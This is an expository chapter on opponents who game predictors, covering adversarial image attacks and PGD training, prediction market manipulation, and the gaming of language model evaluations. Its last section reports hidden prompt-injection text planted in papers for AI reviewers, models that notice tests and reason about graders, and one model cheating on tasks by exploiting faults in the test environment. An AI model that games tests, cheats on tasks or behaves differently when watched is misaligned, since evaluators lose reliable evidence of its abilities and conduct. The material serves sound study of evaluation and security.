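An attacker can fool an image classifier with many tiny changes that add up to a large one. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and calls the picture a dog if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.02, ignoring sign. The attacker can change each number by at most 0.031, which is hard to see. If he moves every number in the direction that lowers the total, the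 total falls by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.9. A picture's score would drop from 1 to −0.9, and the classifier would no longer call it a dog. Random noise of the same size would have far less effect, because most of its changes would cancel out.

An attacker who knows a deep neural network can calculate which direction of change to an image would increase the network's error fastest, even though the network is not a simple weighted sum. The attacker can change the image in one step, or in many small steps, recalculating the direction after each and reducing the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. The second method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

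Mądry and colleagues proposed to train classifiers against the worst permitted change. Let x be an image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's parameters. Let δ be the change, which must belong to a permitted set S, and let L be the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker finds the change δ to each image that most increases the current classifier's loss. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses the classifier parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after those attacks. Since the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, the trainer is a Stackelberg leader in a zero-sum game. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of images with PGD, adjusts the classifier to do better on the altered images, and repeats this many times.

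Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD may stop at one that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and reached peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They took this as evidence that no attack using the same kind of information would find a much higher peak, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

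Their best classifier for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the figure was 46%. Against attackers who could not inspect the classifier, the figures were over 95% and 64%. Resisting attacks also required a much larger network than classifying ordinary images accurately. Later classifiers have done considerably better on the same kind of test.

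### Why refitting works better against a pure opponent

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* likens adversarial training to repeatedly adjusting a model to the data it has caused, and robustness to performative stability.

The comparison of methods is apt, but the objective of Mądry and colleagues is closer to performative optimality, because it measures each classifier's loss after the attacker has responded. This difference mattered in the credit model, where the lender that anticipated its borrowers' responses had a lower loss than the one that kept refitting.

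The two approaches differ less when the attacker is trying to maximise the same loss that the trainer is trying to minimise. If the trainer changes θ very slightly, the attacker will adjust δ slightly too. But δ was already the most damaging change, so this small adjustment has almost no effect on the loss. The trainer can therefore ignore it and still move θ in the right direction. A lender can't ignore borrowers' adjustments in the same way, because borrowers don't choose their files to maximise the lender's error.

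This reasoning, which mathematicians call Danskin's theorem, applies only when there is a single worst attack. If two attacks are equally bad, a small change in the classifier can make the attacker switch from one to the other. In the spam game, the provider's best probability, 5/7, is the point where the two styles are equally profitable. A provider that responds only to the latest attack swings back and forth around that point.

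### Classifiers that choose at random

Image classifiers face the same difficulty if they always give the same answer to the same image. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their model has no equilibrium between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack if the attacker prefers not to make useless changes.

To see why, suppose each picture is a single number, with dogs mostly above 0 and cats mostly below. The classifier labels pictures above 0 "dog" and the rest "cat", and the attacker can move any picture by up to 0.5. He leaves pictures far from 0 alone because he can't change their labels. He moves dogs between 0 and 0.5 to just below 0, and cats between −0.5 and 0 to just above it. Now all the pictures between 0 and 0.5 are cats and all those between −0.5 and 0 are dogs, so the classifier should switch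 its labels for those two strips. But then the same attack helps the classifier label pictures correctly, so the attacker should do something else.

The condition about useless changes is necessary. An attacker who doesn't mind wasted effort might push every picture as far towards 0 as he can. The two groups then overlap more, but 0 is still the best dividing line, so neither side has a reason to change.

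Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose one permitted change to a picture fools classifier A and a different one fools classifier B, but no permitted change fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier he faces always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier after receiving the picture, the attacker succeeds only half the time, even if he knows both classifiers and the odds. Randomizing doesn't help on pictures where a single permitted change fools both.

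Choosing a classifier at random is different from letting several classifiers vote. A vote combines them into one fixed classifier, and an attacker only needs to find a change that fools the majority. With a random choice, a classifier in the minority still makes its share of the decisions.

On CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture was right 55% of the time against a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Against a second type of attack, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 35%. A better attack on the mixture could lower its accuracy.

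A random choice also protects less if the attacker can retry without penalty. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three tries. This matters a great deal when one success is enough, as when someone wants to get a single piece of malicious software past a scanner. It may matter less for spam, where the sender's income depends on the share of messages that get through.

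### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In a test of a defence, the attacker and defender should move in the same order as they do in use. Attackers can study a defence once it is in use and respond to it, so a tester who only tries attacks that existed before the defence has let the defender move last. In the spam game, a filter that always watches for invoices would catch everything in an archive of invoices, but this perfect score would not show how well the filter would do against a spammer who can send advertisements.

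Image classifiers have often failed in this way. Pinot and colleagues report that five earlier defences, each combining several classifiers, all later proved ineffective against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. A defence may also make the most damaging direction hard to calculate even though damaging changes are still possible. PGD then fails, but an attacker who finds another way to search will succeed.

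A successful attack therefore proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but many failed attacks don't prove that it is robust, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places. The 46% that Mądry and colleagues report is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack could only lower the figure. They acknowledged the need for outside testing by publishing their code and inviting other researchers to attack their classifiers.

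The tester should know the defence about as well as a determined attacker could. If the defence is random, the tester should know the probabilities but not the result of each draw, which the defender can keep secret. A tester who doesn't know that the defence is random may waste effort fooling one classifier instead of looking for a change that fools several.

Go is a second example, in which the opponent changes the position on the board. By 2022 the program KataGo played far better than any human. A group that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave then trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won most of their games against KataGo, even though they would lose to human amateurs. Their most successful method led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and wrongly judge it safe until it was too late to save the stones. Strong human players could learn and use the method.

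KataGo had become strong by playing against copies of itself. Those copies had the same blind spot, so they never exploited it. A program can be stronger than all its usual opponents without playing an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent could exploit.

Researchers later tried to defend the Go program by training it on the positions where it had failed, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but in tests published in 2024 none reliably stopped attackers newly trained to beat them. Go should favour the defender, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can only choose legal moves. Developers of language models face the same problem and also have to test their safeguards against people who know how the safeguards work and adapt to them.

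### Attackers without goals or costs

In much of this research, a computer searches for the most damaging change to an image, such as a picture of a frog, but no one gains if the classifier calls the frog a bird. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objects to security claims based on such studies. It says that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a real system, with a plausibly motivated attacker, to which those rules apply.

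The usual rule for images, that the change must be too small to see, often doesn't fit real attackers. A spammer who hides his text in a picture doesn't mind if the picture looks odd, as long as people can read the text. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could remove the sign. The rule doesn't limit these attackers, so a classifier that resists invisible changes may not stop them. In other respects, the rule gives the attacker too much power. Pinot and colleagues admit that their unrestricted attacker could alter every image a car's camera receives on any trip, which they call highly unrealistic.

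Worst-case research is defensible as engineering, like designing a bridge to withstand the worst possible wind. The minimax formula gives a guarantee against every permitted change, whether an enemy, a dirty lens or bad luck causes it. This guarantee is especially useful when the defender doesn't know the attackers' costs, which the experiments with email showed are hard to learn from past data.

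But the guarantee reduces performance if real opponents have narrower aims. On the four collections of email, the filter designed for a worst-case sender beat the one that ignored senders, but lost 57 of its 59 decisive comparisons with the Nash filter. A provider with a good idea of what spammers earn and what their changes cost can use that knowledge in a Nash filter, while one that guesses wrongly may be safer with the worst-case filter.

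An adversarial example found in a laboratory is therefore evidence of what a second-order agent could do, but not evidence that anyone is doing it. To find out whether people attack a classifier this way, researchers would have to examine the inputs it receives in use and ask whether someone altered them, what that person gained, and whether an easier method was available.

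## Prediction markets and the people who manipulate them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing if she loses, so a trader who thinks she has a 60% chance of winning should buy at any price below 60 cents. People therefore read the price as a probability. The predictor is the crowd of traders, and anyone with money can join it. Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can often see what a suspected manipulator did and what it cost him, which is rarely possible with spam or altered images.

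Much of what people do with prediction market prices is first-order. A donor may give money to a candidate because the price implies she has a good chance of winning. A trader who buys because he thinks the price is too low is also using it as information. His order pushes the price up, but he would rather it stayed still until he finished buying. A manipulator's conduct is second-order because he buys to move the price, perhaps to impress the donor.

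Someone can also bet on an event and then make it happen. He pays the market price for each contract and collects a dollar, so he profits only to the extent that the market was wrong when he bought. This too is second-order conduct, but he carries it out by changing the outcome. He wants this forecast to fail in the direction of his bet, unlike an opponent who wants every forecast to fail. If he instead alters the record that the exchange uses to settle the contract, he is gaming in the strict sense.

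### What it is worth to move a price

Suppose a share that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 50 cents, and the candidate's true chance of winning is 50%. A supporter buys 20,000 shares, and each thousand raise the price by one cent, so he pays 70 cents for the last one. He pays an average of 60 cents a share, or $12,000 in total. The shares are worth $10,000 on average, so he expects to lose $2,000. But suppose each extra cent in the price brings the campaign $200 in donations, which he values as much as his own money. The 20-cent rise then brings in $4,000, and he expects to come out $2,000 ahead.

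He couldn't do better by buying more or fewer shares. At 70 cents, one more share would lose him 20 cents on average and raise the price just enough to bring in another 20 cents in donations.

If other traders expect him to do this and sell one share for every two he buys, his 20,000 shares lift the price only to 60 cents. He expects to lose $1,000 on the trade and gains $2,000 in donations, so his net gain halves to $1,000. If the others were certain that he knew nothing, and had enough money, they would sell him all 20,000 shares at 50 cents. He would then lose nothing on average, but he would gain no donations.

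These figures assume that the price moves in a straight line, that he pays no fees and doesn't mind risk, that he holds the shares until the election, and that the donations don't change the candidate's chances. Most importantly, the price has to stay up long enough for donors to see it. If it falls back within minutes, he has probably spent the money without attracting any donations.

### How a manipulator can make prices more accurate

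A manipulator's expected loss is other traders' expected gain. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that this money can attract people who know more about the event, which can make prices more accurate. They start from Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading and add a trader who wants the price to be close to his own target.

The simplest version of Kyle's model shows how this works. Dealers see the total of all orders but not who placed them, and they set the price at their best estimate of the event's chance. One trader can pay for research that reveals the true chance. Other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to it, and the researcher can hide his orders among theirs. His expected profit is

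½ × s × u,

where s is the typical error in the price without research and u is the typical size of the uninformed orders, after purchases and sales cancel out.

Suppose s is 10 cents and u is 10,000 shares. Research then earns $500. If it costs $700, nobody does it, and the price is typically 10 points away from the true chance. Now suppose manipulators' unpredictable orders double u to 20,000 shares. Research then earns $1,000, so someone pays for it, and the typical error falls to about 7 points.

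The improvement comes entirely from the decision to do research. If research cost $300, someone would already be doing it, and the manipulators would not affect accuracy. The researcher would trade twice as much, exactly offsetting the extra noise. If research cost $2,000, the manipulators' losses would be too small to pay for it.

Hanson and Oprea also find that the average target has no effect on prices if other traders are uncertain about the exact target. If dealers expect a campaign to buy 20,000 shares, they subtract 20,000 from the orders they see before setting the price. The campaign is in the same position as the borrowers who all inflate their credit files. It gains nothing by buying, but if it stopped, dealers would interpret the missing orders as bad news and lower the price.

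The argument depends on the other traders having considerable money and knowledge. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier draft, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, so they will stake large sums on any bet that is favourable on average. Traders must also be able to uncover the truth through effort before the price has had its effect. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the argument, adds that almost anyone must be able to trade, and that the market improves as more wealthy interests are *known* to want to manipulate it. The argument is much weaker when the manipulator is secret and the market is small and open to few people.

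### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in experimental markets in 2006. An asset was worth 0, 40 or 100, and each trader received a clue that ruled out one wrong value. If the asset was worth 40, for example, some traders knew that it wasn't worth 0 and others knew that it wasn't worth 100, so they could be sure of the value only by combining their clues. In some markets, the experimenters also paid certain traders extra for a high price. These traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this when they decided which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as in the markets without these payments.

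A price can be slightly wrong without misleading anyone, so later experiments added observers who had to make forecasts from the price. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders had a stake in what the observers forecast and tried to manipulate the price, but the forecasts did not become less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found the opposite in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Manipulators with plenty of money and no aim except to manipulate the market could destroy its ability to reveal what traders knew, and the observers were misled.

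The two results are compatible because Hanson and Oprea's argument requires informed traders who can afford to bet against the manipulator. The experimental conditions also favored the argument in one respect, since the traders knew that someone in the room had the answer, whereas traders in an election market can't be sure that anyone does.

Manipulation can also do harm when prices stay accurate. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers could base decisions on a market price, but they underused the information in it when there were manipulators in the market. Suspicion alone had a similar effect, and managers chose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the market. A rumour of manipulation may therefore be enough to make a company ignore its own market.

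### Short attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected evidence from three periods of American election betting. In the most dramatic attack, on the exchange TradeSports on 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales pushed the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 points to 10 in three minutes. Within five minutes of the start, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A slower attack in September cut the price by 13 points, and the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

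If the October trader had bought his contracts back immediately, he would have lost more than 10% of his money. But Rhode and Strumpf point out that he may have wanted the publicity he got. He invested about $20,000, and newspapers and magazines reported the fall in price widely. A full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, one of the papers that covered it, would have cost $200,000. Nobody established his motive, but a trader who wanted only to sell would normally have tried to get a better price.

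New York had a much larger betting market between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people there bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers often accused them of trying to make their candidates look strong. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 such charges. Nineteen alleged bets meant to push the odds away from their proper level. The other 27 concerned either sham bets between friends or bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at flattering odds and withdrew it when another person accepted.

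The bluffs and sham bets had little or no effect on the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points when there was an alleged Republican attack, then recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 points when there was an alleged Democratic attack, and most of that rise disappeared on the second day. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack. These figures measure price changes around accusations, and some of the accusations may have been false. Real news could have moved the odds and prompted the losing side to complain.

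To avoid this problem, one of the two researchers attacked the Iowa Electronic Markets himself in 2000. He made 11 planned trades worth $3,116 in total, about 2% of all the money traded on that election. He used a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to support, so the trades could not reflect any news about the candidates. He also traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a rumour would be hard to check.

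On average, his trades raised the price by 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve. Iowa ran two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and one on the parties' shares of the vote. When he attacked only one, the price in the other hardly moved. If traders had mistaken his orders for news, both prices should have moved.

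### The trader who lost $7 million

Prices on the exchange Intrade stayed out of line for much longer during the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained a record of every transaction, with account numbers but no names. One account, which they call Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama. It lost $6,882,186, by far the largest loss in the market. It supplied about a third of all the money on Romney in the last two weeks.

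On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's list of waiting orders included bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 points, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 had to fill all of these orders first. For several hours nobody did, even though his price was rising on the rival exchange Betfair. Trader B spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to keep Obama's Intrade price from rising. He stopped at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state, and the price quickly jumped to the level on Betfair.

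This looks like an attempt to keep Romney's supporters hopeful while they could still vote, but Rothschild and Sethi don't claim to have proved it. Trader B may have believed Romney would win, though in that case he would have got a better price on Betfair, which was harder for Americans to use. Or he might have been protecting himself against stock market losses. That would have made sense in 2004, when shares rose with Bush's chances, but in 2012 they moved slightly the other way. Manipulation fits the timing best, but the evidence is circumstantial.

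If Hanson and Oprea are right, Trader B's millions should have attracted people to bet against him. They did, and one trader who bet heavily on Obama made $867,059. Yet for months Obama's contract cost 5 to 10 points less on Intrade than on Betfair. Someone could have bought it at 70 cents on Intrade and sold it at 78 on Betfair, making 8 cents whoever won, minus Betfair's cut of any winnings there. But this would have tied up 92 cents until the election, in two accounts and two currencies. On election night, breaking through Trader B's wall of orders would have taken over $100,000, and traders had no quick way to send money to Intrade. Plenty of people could see that the price was wrong but lacked the ready money to correct it.

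Rothschild and Sethi doubt that Trader B met any wider goal. People were already discussing possible manipulation, and the gap between the exchanges was easy to see. They also found that the market forecast the election well overall, although 87% of the traders never switched sides. Even so, they note that someone could distort a price that shaped news coverage for less than the cost of a prime-time television commercial.

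### Manipulations that lasted for two months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment than the one in Iowa. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They pushed prices up by 5 points in one group and down by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They then compared average prices in the first two groups.

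| Time since the trade | Gap between the two groups | Share of the original gap that had closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The estimate at 60 days has a 95% range of roughly 3 to 8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect of the manipulation faded faster in busier markets. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with above-average trading in the previous day and 8.1 points in the rest. It was 5.3 points where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 7.7 points elsewhere, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Traders who can look up another estimate have less reason to trust the market price.

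Rasooly and Rozzi offer a model in which a manipulated price persists for two reasons. Traders dislike risk, so each bets only a little against a price that seems wrong. They may also treat the price as evidence and change their minds. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs range evenly from 0% to 100%, only about 40% of a 5-point rise disappears even if nobody learns from the price, and none of it disappears if traders adopt the price as their own belief.

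The size of these markets matters just as much. Manifold used its own currency, which users could donate to charity but not cash out, and the researchers excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than about $2. An automated market maker set the prices by holding "yes" and "no" shares and keeping the product of the two numbers constant after each trade. If it holds 1,000 of each, someone can raise the price from 50% to 55% by spending about 106 units of currency on 201 "yes" shares. A trader who knew that 50% was right could then expect to make about 5 units by pushing the price back. At Manifold's exchange rate, that was five cents for charity, too little to pay for much research.

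The researchers repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap again shrank over the following days without closing. The sample was too small to measure the speed well, but the effect clearly didn't vanish at once when real money was at stake.

Iowa's prices recovered in half a day, while Manifold's had not recovered in two months. Part of the difference is statistical, because 11 trades are too few to detect a small lasting effect that 817 can detect. But Iowa's two contracts also concerned a presidential election that traders followed every day, whereas the average Manifold market had attracted 27 traders by the time of the experiment. The Manifold result therefore doesn't show that a 5-point push would last for months in a large election market. But Rasooly and Rozzi suggest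 that a push of the same size might last longer in a very valuable market, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might think that anyone spending so much must know something.

### Changing the event or the record

Other traders can correct a false price unless someone is about to make it true. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 10 cents, each thousand shares bought raise the price by one cent, and the buyer can make the event happen. He buys 20,000 shares at an average of 20 cents, pays $4,000 and collects $20,000. Traders who did honest research, knew the event was unlikely and sold to him lose money to him.

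A deeper market makes the price harder to manipulate, but it worsens this problem by increasing the reward for tampering with the event itself. If it took twice as many shares to move the price by a cent, the campaign supporter in the earlier example would gain half as much from manipulating the price. But the man who can cause the event would pay only $3,000 for his 20,000 shares, and he could buy many more before the price moved enough to expose him.

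Tampering can also make an accurate contract price an inaccurate forecast of the event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a city's temperature will pass 30 degrees and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that someone will warm the official thermometer past that mark. A contract that pays $1 if the official reading passes 30 degrees is then worth 19 cents. That price matches the chance of a payout but is 9 percentage points higher than the chance that the city's temperature will actually pass 30 degrees.

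In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, openly and deliberately changed an event that people had bet on. They had bet about $84,000 on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket on which words the company would use in its quarterly call with investors. At the end of the call, Armstrong said that he had been following the market, and then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". There is no evidence that he had bet on the words himself, and he treated the episode as a joke, but people who had bet against those words being used lost money.

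The following month, someone made a false edit to an online map that determined the result of a Polymarket contract. The contract was on fighting in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the map came from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. On the night of 15 November, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there. The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and removed it. Its statement didn't mention betting, and the suspicion that someone made the edit to win a bet rests on its timing.

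Bookmakers face the same problem in sport. Also in November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with taking bribes to rig particular pitches so that gamblers could win bets on them. Both men pleaded not guilty. A single pitch is an attractive target because one player controls it and spoiling it may hardly affect the game. In response, Major League Baseball announced that its authorised bookmakers would limit bets on individual pitches to $200 and stop customers from combining them with other bets for larger prizes.

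A limit of this kind reduces the reward for each bet, although a group can get round it by using many accounts. Under American law, federally regulated exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and a contract on one word in a speech has difficulty meeting that standard. Kalshi also forbids people to trade on outcomes they can influence. This ban removes the simplest motive for tampering, but it would not have stopped Armstrong if, as seems likely, he had no bet.

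Exchanges can make manipulation harder by requiring two independent records to agree before they pay out. Whoever edited the map would then have had to change a second record too. But honest records sometimes disagree, particularly about a front line, and the exchange then needs someone to decide between them. Traders with money at stake would also have a reason to pressure that person.

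## Language models that are tested

Language models are programs that are trained on text and can answer questions and write code. Developers test them to predict what they will be able to do and how they will behave in use. The test is the predictor, and the score is its prediction. No event settles a test score the way one settles a bet in a prediction market, and customers and governments may act on the score long before anyone knows how accurate it was.

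Three parties can distort the score. Developers can train or select models to do well on a particular test. Outsiders can write text to sway a language model used as a judge. The tested model can behave differently because it detects the test.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Anyone can type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the Arena had let some companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

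Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If such errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average, even if nobody misled voters or trained on the questions.

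Private testing can also help a company find a model that really is better. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, so the first should win about 55% of votes against the second. Some of that gap may be real and some may be luck (the regressional Goodhart effect), and readers who see only the higher score can't tell how much is luck. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once. Their simulation is a poor guide to the size of the problem, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

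Companies that take part also collect the voters' questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to the Arena's. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. The gain is partly an improvement, since the model gets better at what Arena users ask for. But anyone who uses the score to predict general ability will expect too much. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in its rules and inside knowledge of them.

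### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A score can mislead people even if nobody games it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One test, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so it rejected many correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for better coding to raise it.

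OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. It examined one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. Contamination raises scores, and it can help a model pass an over-strict test that an uncontaminated model would fail. For example, one hidden test required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

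Neither problem is gaming in itself. An over-strict test gives wrong results whether or not anyone reacts to it, and contamination can happen by accident because developers train on the public code the problems come from. Training on the problems to raise a score would be gaming, but the audit doesn't show that any developer did this. Epoch AI also labels the test flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

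OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task without cheating, because some have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes, and a model may guess or remember what an overly strict test requires.

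### Text written for an automated judge

A peer reviewer's report is partly a prediction of whether a paper will prove sound and useful. In 2025, people found research papers with hidden instructions telling language models to review them favourably. A human reader would normally miss the instructions, but a reviewer who gave the paper to a language model might get a review that followed them. This is gaming in the strict sense. Like the borrower who polishes her file, the author doesn't care whether the verdict is right.

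Conference organisers treated such instructions as misconduct, even where they had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke that rule. This defence is weak when the hidden text is a request for praise, because a request for an odd but harmless phrase would expose those reviewers just as well, and organisers can set that kind of trap themselves.

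Hidden text is also a poor gamble once organisers look for it. Suppose a paper has three reviewers, each with a 20% chance of handing the work to a language model, so the chance that at least one does is about 49%. If the paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and the text adds 10 percentage points when at least one reviewer uses a model, it adds about 5 points on average. If organisers reject any paper in which they find such text, adding it lowers the overall chance of acceptance when the chance of discovery exceeds 14%. Software can easily search every submission, so organisers should be able to exceed that figure, at least for the tricks they know.

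Someone can also plant instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read while working for a user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), its safety report on a new family of models, gives scores for resisting such instructions in search results and the output of other programs. GPT-5.1 scored 0.42, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.91. These scores measure resistance to known attacks, and as with image classifiers, an attacker who has studied the new model may succeed more often.

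An automated judge can also have a weakness that nobody set out to exploit. HealthBench Professional grades medical answers against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, and the adjustment cut its score from 48.0 to 39.6. This is the same remedy as giving less weight to an easily faked habit in a loan score, and it has the same drawback, since it also penalizes answers that are long for good reasons.

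### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI measures a broader category it calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in tests of its conduct, especially on impossible coding tasks.

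OpenAI suggests that researchers can treat results affected by metagaming like results from contaminated tests. A model may behave well because it expects a grader, or carelessly because it takes the situation for a toy exercise, and in either case its conduct may not carry over to real use. So a test is less informative when the model is aware of it, but that awareness alone doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low.

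A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how much its awareness of being tested affects its behavior. The model may write that something looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway, or it may react to the test without mentioning it. OpenAI had another model rate how badly metagaming undermined each result, but OpenAI acknowledges that these ratings are based on the written reasoning and don't establish causation.

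A model's awareness of its graders may also matter during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Schoen and others (2025), who trained models to behave better. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### One model, three estimates

Cheating can make the results of an ability test almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It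 detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

METR's estimate depends on how it counts the attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The middle column below gives its success rate under each way of counting, and the last column gives METR's actual estimates.

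| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) |
| Leave it out | 50% | 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating can also bias the result, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, the exclusion left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

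The choice also depends on what the score is meant to predict. A company that wants working software should count a cheat as a failure, because cheating doesn't produce that software. Someone worried about what the model could do without restrictions may care more about the upper figures, since finding a flaw in a test environment also takes skill. METR judged from other evidence, including results that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

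METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from the test itself, and two testers could get different rates from the same model. METR's post may also not be fully independent, because OpenAI reviewed and approved it before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since a developer that catches this much would probably catch worse behavior too. It says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

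### Agents that studied their scorer

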